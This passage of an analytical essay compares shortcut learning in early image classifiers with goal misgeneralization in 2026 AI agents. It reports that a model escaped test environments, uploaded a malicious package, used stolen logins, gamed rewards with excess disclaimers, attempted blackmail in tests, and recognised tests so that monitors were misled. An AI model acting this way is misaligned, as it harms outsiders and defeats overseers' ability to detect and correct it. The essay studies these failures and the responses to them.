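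The most substantial early steps were changes to training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed in February that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as being impossible to complete or allowing the model to succeed by cheating.

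Anthropic acted on those faults before it knew of any harm to outsiders, much earlier than most researchers acted on shortcuts in chest X-rays. However, the February and April repairs mainly fixed faulty rewards, so they addressed reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization.

### What they did afterwards

After the July incidents, Anthropic briefly paused its internal cybersecurity tests and paused higher-risk training for several weeks. It built a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the Hugging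 Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking.

The October cases also led Anthropic to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report on the plan, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs offline and OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

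| Response | Date | What prompted it | Effect on a wrong goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | A forecast about capabilities | None, since they address misuse and theft |
| Anthropic's first detailed alignment assessment | May 2025 | Earlier research on misalignment | May detect it |
| Anthropic's rollback and freeze | February and April 2026 | Cheating and faulty tasks in training | Prevents some by correcting the reward |
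| Anthropic's pauses and blocking monitors | August 2026 | Break-ins | Contains it |
| OpenAI's pause of its largest planned run | August 2026 | A break-in and a forecast | Allows time for other work |
| Anthropic's tests modelled on the break-ins | By September 2026 | Break-ins | May detect a known kind |
| Anthropic's wider training on tasks a model should abandon | By September 2026 | Earlier experiments, then the break-ins | May correct it |
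| No live web access in Anthropic's internal evaluations | October 2026 | Unintended actions on real sites | Contains it |
| OpenAI's offline training and fast halt | By November 2026 | Escapes from test and training environments | Contains it |

In most of the later responses, developers confined the model instead of changing what it had learned. That was a sensible priority, since Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly sealed. But a sealed environment protects outsiders only while the model stays in it, and companies train these models to release them.

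### Who warns and who decides

The separation between disciplines may have delayed the warnings about distribution shift, but it explains little about the AI companies today, because they already know the problem exists. Anthropic's own researchers analysed its incidents and published an unflattering account. OpenAI quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence.

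Authority to act on a known risk is harder to assess. In Pittsburgh, the team that found the asthma rule could reject the neural network. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, top leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. People who see a danger can therefore report it to those in charge, but cannot necessarily stop a release.

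Anthropic has given METR wide access for its investigation of the break-ins. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. This is far more outside scrutiny than anyone gave an image classifier in 2011, though it began after the harm and Anthropic had to agree to the terms.

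### Tests that still resemble training

Anthropic's release tests did not reveal misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs about whether the environment was real. Testers had to think of that combination before they could check for it, whereas image researchers could use other people's photographs.

Running more of the same tests would have helped very little. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July comprised six runs out of about 141,000 transcripts. An audit of 1,000 of these transcripts, chosen at random, would have had a

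1 − (1 − 6/141,000)^1,000 ≈ 4%

chance of including even one of the six. Once Anthropic built a simulation with the right ingredients, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The 82% exaggerates the danger in ordinary use, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke such actions. Still, finding the right situation mattered far more than increasing the number of runs.

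Training may also have encouraged the model to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic notes that many of its training tasks take place in simulations, so models may lean towards assuming they are in one when they are uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that 99.9% of a model's training took place in simulations, and that it then finds evidence 50 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds of being in a simulation fall from 999 to 1 to about 20 to 1, which is still a probability of about 95%. Like the grass behind the cows, the cue was reliable in training but fails on real systems, where an error does most harm.

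This cannot fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence without the preceding task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the task seems to have affected how the model interpreted the evidence. Even a correct estimate of 95% that the system was not real would leave a one-in-twenty chance of attacking somebody's real computer.

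Training and testing a model offline could strengthen its tendency to associate its surroundings with a simulation. A model that gets access to the live internet only after release has even less experience of acting where its mistakes affect other people. Developers could reduce this risk by building more realistic copies of the web, but they would have to show that the copies are realistic enough. This is difficult because the model can look for signs of a copy that its developers overlooked.

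Newer models did better in Anthropic's simulation, with Claude Mythos 5.1 taking a severely harmful action in 33% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. Both took such actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. One model might do harm only when its surroundings really are simulated, while another might describe its surroundings as simulated whenever its task requires harm. The two could get the same score in the simulation but would behave differently on the real internet, where nobody can responsibly run the test.

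Good results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's claim that newer models no longer show the behaviour that had led Claude to attempt blackmail in tests. But in the system card for an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic chose not to give full results from a set of tests involving extreme misconduct. In a passage that the blogger Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that the model had often said it was being tested, so the results were not a reliable guide to real situations. Training may have removed the blackmail behaviour, but a good test score alone would not establish that.

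Monitoring models as they work can catch some of what tests miss. Anthropic's new blocking program reliably caught the behaviour in the company's incidents. Another new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But it detected another model's attack only because that model had written about the harm in its reasoning, so neither showing nor hiding the reasoning would work for both models.

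### What competition rewarded

Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 is a close modern parallel to the two rules for cows and camels. The company had trained only one version on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits. The other version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Anthropic released this second version because employees found it much more usable.

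Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. Staff had worried that the tasks made the model lazy, but later experiments did not support this, and the omission probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour. At the time, the company had only weak evidence of a safety benefit and much better evidence of what users would like. Machine-learning authors faced a similar choice between a higher benchmark score and an optional cross-dataset test, although user preferences are more useful to a company than a benchmark ranking.

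Competition did not determine every decision. In April, before it knew of the break-ins, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. But the company had decided that its models had become valuable targets for thieves, so the move does not show how much it would give up solely to correct a wrong goal.

The pauses show the same limits. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described OpenAI as pausing frontier training and shifting resources to safety on August 18. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the company's highest category of hacking ability and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release. Neither the incident nor the rating led OpenAI to abandon the product, though one can reasonably see this as a policy working as designed,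 with stricter precautions for a more dangerous model.

Both companies have asked for rules that would bind their rivals too. Anthropic wants a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development, and OpenAI wants governments to change the incentives. The invented conference author had the same reason to want a rule requiring everyone to report a cross-dataset test. A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. But it gives up little by asking for a common rule until somebody proposes one with a definite limit, so such requests are much weaker evidence of that preference than a pause.

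### A partial remedy

Training can expose some wrong goals if it includes situations where the right and wrong goals require different actions. To teach a model to respect limits, Anthropic's engineers take an ordinary task, add a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible, and reward the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. If "finish the task" and "finish the task within the rules" had previously always earned the same reward, the altered task distinguishes them, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

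To measure the effect, Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 from a half-trained copy, using a wider range of these tasks. It then scored the models from 1 (best) to 10 for biased reasoning, meaning the selective use of evidence to justify carrying on.

| Version of Mythos 5 | Average score for biased reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| Half-trained | About 5.2 |
| Trained further with more tasks that teach limits | About 2.8 |
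| Released | About 4.1 |

The improvement is encouraging because it appeared in twelve simulated scenarios, not just on the training tasks. But another model did the scoring, and the scenarios were chosen to provoke this particular fault. The method also requires developers to imagine a situation and decide on the right action, which was easier after the break-ins than before.

The tasks may not be correcting goal misgeneralization at all. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking was the main reason its models differed in their attempts to escape simulated test environments. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, that model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. The experiment shows that flawed rewards can produce such attacks, but not that they caused the real incidents. Anthropic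 found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

Even a correct diagnosis can be difficult to act on. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms. Some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning to decide its reward, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic later added monitors to training, but had to modify them so that the model would not learn to evade them. Developers of earlier classifiers did not have to worry that checking for a shortcut might teach the classifier to hide it.

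### Who pays for a mistake

Much of the direct harm from the break-ins fell on outsiders. Fifteen systems installed the malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, a public repository for Python software. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but that could not undo the access. A faster halt in the laboratory would have helped only if somebody had noticed the upload.

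Developers now bear some of the consequences too. OpenAI lost days of training in September, and both companies had to disclose the incidents to people they had harmed or alarmed. The law may add to the pressure. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices meet new requirements in California and the European Union. The incidents cannot have prompted the framework, because it came before the summer's disclosures.

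Model failures affect developers less directly than they affect consumer lenders, which lose their own money when a model is wrong. A developer can profit from a more capable model while its failures damage someone else's computer. But developers are more directly affected than researchers working on image benchmarks, who might never hear that a classifier had failed.

### How well the comparison holds

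| Proposed cause of neglect | Image classifiers around 2011 | Leading AI developers in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate disciplines | Partly overcome by researchers within the field | Mostly overcome, but safety staff may lack the power to stop a release |
| Standard tests | Missed shortcuts, though a second dataset could expose some | Missed the break-ins, and models may recognise the tests |
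| Rewards | Favoured benchmark scores | Favour usable and capable models, with more pressure for safety |
| Missing remedy | No reliable fix, but checking was fairly cheap | Some promising fixes, but checking is open-ended |
| Cost of error | Mostly fell on researchers and later users | Falls on outsiders, with some cost to developers |

Developers' awareness and resources have improved the most, and the earlier record is now a poor guide to their awareness. Torralba and Efros thought that properly checking even one dataset for misleading backgrounds would take too much labelled data. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts after its initial search missed the January incident.

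The comparison with the earlier record may be too optimistic about testing. A classifier trained on photographs of cows does not change its answers when it detects a test, or use a stolen password, as an agent might. If the classifier fails, its developer can withdraw it and retrain it with more photographs of cows on beaches. With an agent, the first clear evidence of a wrong goal may be an action that nobody can reverse, and later versions may be harder to examine.

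### Will small failures prompt enough action?

Some people expect visible failures to lead developers to correct course. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* recommends small steps and real-world testing because theory alone cannot predict every problem. The events of 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, which led to pauses and better tests. Anthropic's newer models behaved less harmfully in most of those tests. Anthropic called the summer's incidents "valuable warning shots".

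Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not wait for a signal everyone will recognise. He described a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but five of eight groups of three did nothing. He argued that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable, even for people who have already noticed the smoke. He thought there would be no comparable signal that AI as capable as humans was close.

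The break-ins do not directly test his argument, which concerned the arrival of such AI, not small failures of existing systems. They did make it easier to discuss slowing down. But a fire alarm is supposed to settle how much slowing is justified, and developers and their critics still disagree about that.

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that even the COVID-19 pandemic had not led governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous or better at spreading. Since the pandemic had not led to this fairly simple ban, he saw little reason to expect a smaller AI disaster to lead to a much harder ban.

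The companies moved faster in 2026 than that comparison might suggest. But they were repairing their own systems, which is easier than getting governments to agree on a ban, and most of the repairs strengthened containment. The pandemic isn't conclusive evidence either, because people still disagreed about whether research had anything to do with its origin, whereas there was no doubt about whose models had broken into Hugging Face. A clear cause should make it easier to respond, but the response may still be insufficient.

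The dispute depends partly on how many failures people will get to learn from. Suppose that each serious failure has a chance *q* of being irreversible, independently of the others. The chance of having at least ten reversible failures first is

(1 − *q*)^10

which is about 90% if *q* is 1% and about 11% if *q* is 20%. Optimists can point out that every known failure so far has been limited. Pessimists can answer that *q* should rise as models become more capable, and that a system with a wrong goal might behave well until failure is irreversible. Ten reversible failures would also teach little if developers corrected only the visible behaviour each time.

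The earlier record offers some support to both sides. Medical researchers had striking examples of shortcuts, but the available counts do not establish that they began routinely testing models at other hospitals. Language researchers quickly adopted a simple check, but nobody has an equally simple way to check whether a model has learned the wrong goal.

### Signs that developers are acting on the warnings

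A developer that took the warnings seriously would sometimes delay or change a release because of a bad alignment test, before anyone outside the company was harmed. The clearest example would be choosing the less popular of two models because it behaved better. Anthropic says it will no longer accept the compromise it made with Mythos 5. Its next such choice will be better evidence than this promise, if it publishes the results for both versions.

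Tests should also include situations that the developer did not design. Outside evaluators could keep some scenarios secret and publish how many changes expose a wrong goal, a count that Shah and colleagues proposed. A falling failure rate on copies of the 2026 break-ins would be less informative, since developers now train and test with those incidents in mind.

Another useful measure would be how long developers take to find an incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. If developers find comparable incidents within hours, monitoring has improved, even if they report more of them. A drop in reported incidents would be harder to interpret, because models might be behaving better or people might be looking less carefully.

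Outside investigators should be able to publish conclusions the company dislikes. For its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic let an internal team and some outside reviewers see the redacted passages and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Publishing such comments regularly would help readers judge what a company had withheld. It would also help if OpenAI reported how often its leaders reject its safety group's advice, and if employees could speak to evaluators under rules both sides had agreed on beforehand.

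Written safety arguments will matter if they can stop or change a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, as an aspiration. Almost any company can produce a document, so a stronger sign that the documentation affects decisions would be a training run that OpenAI cancelled or redesigned because its staff could not make the safety argument convincingly.
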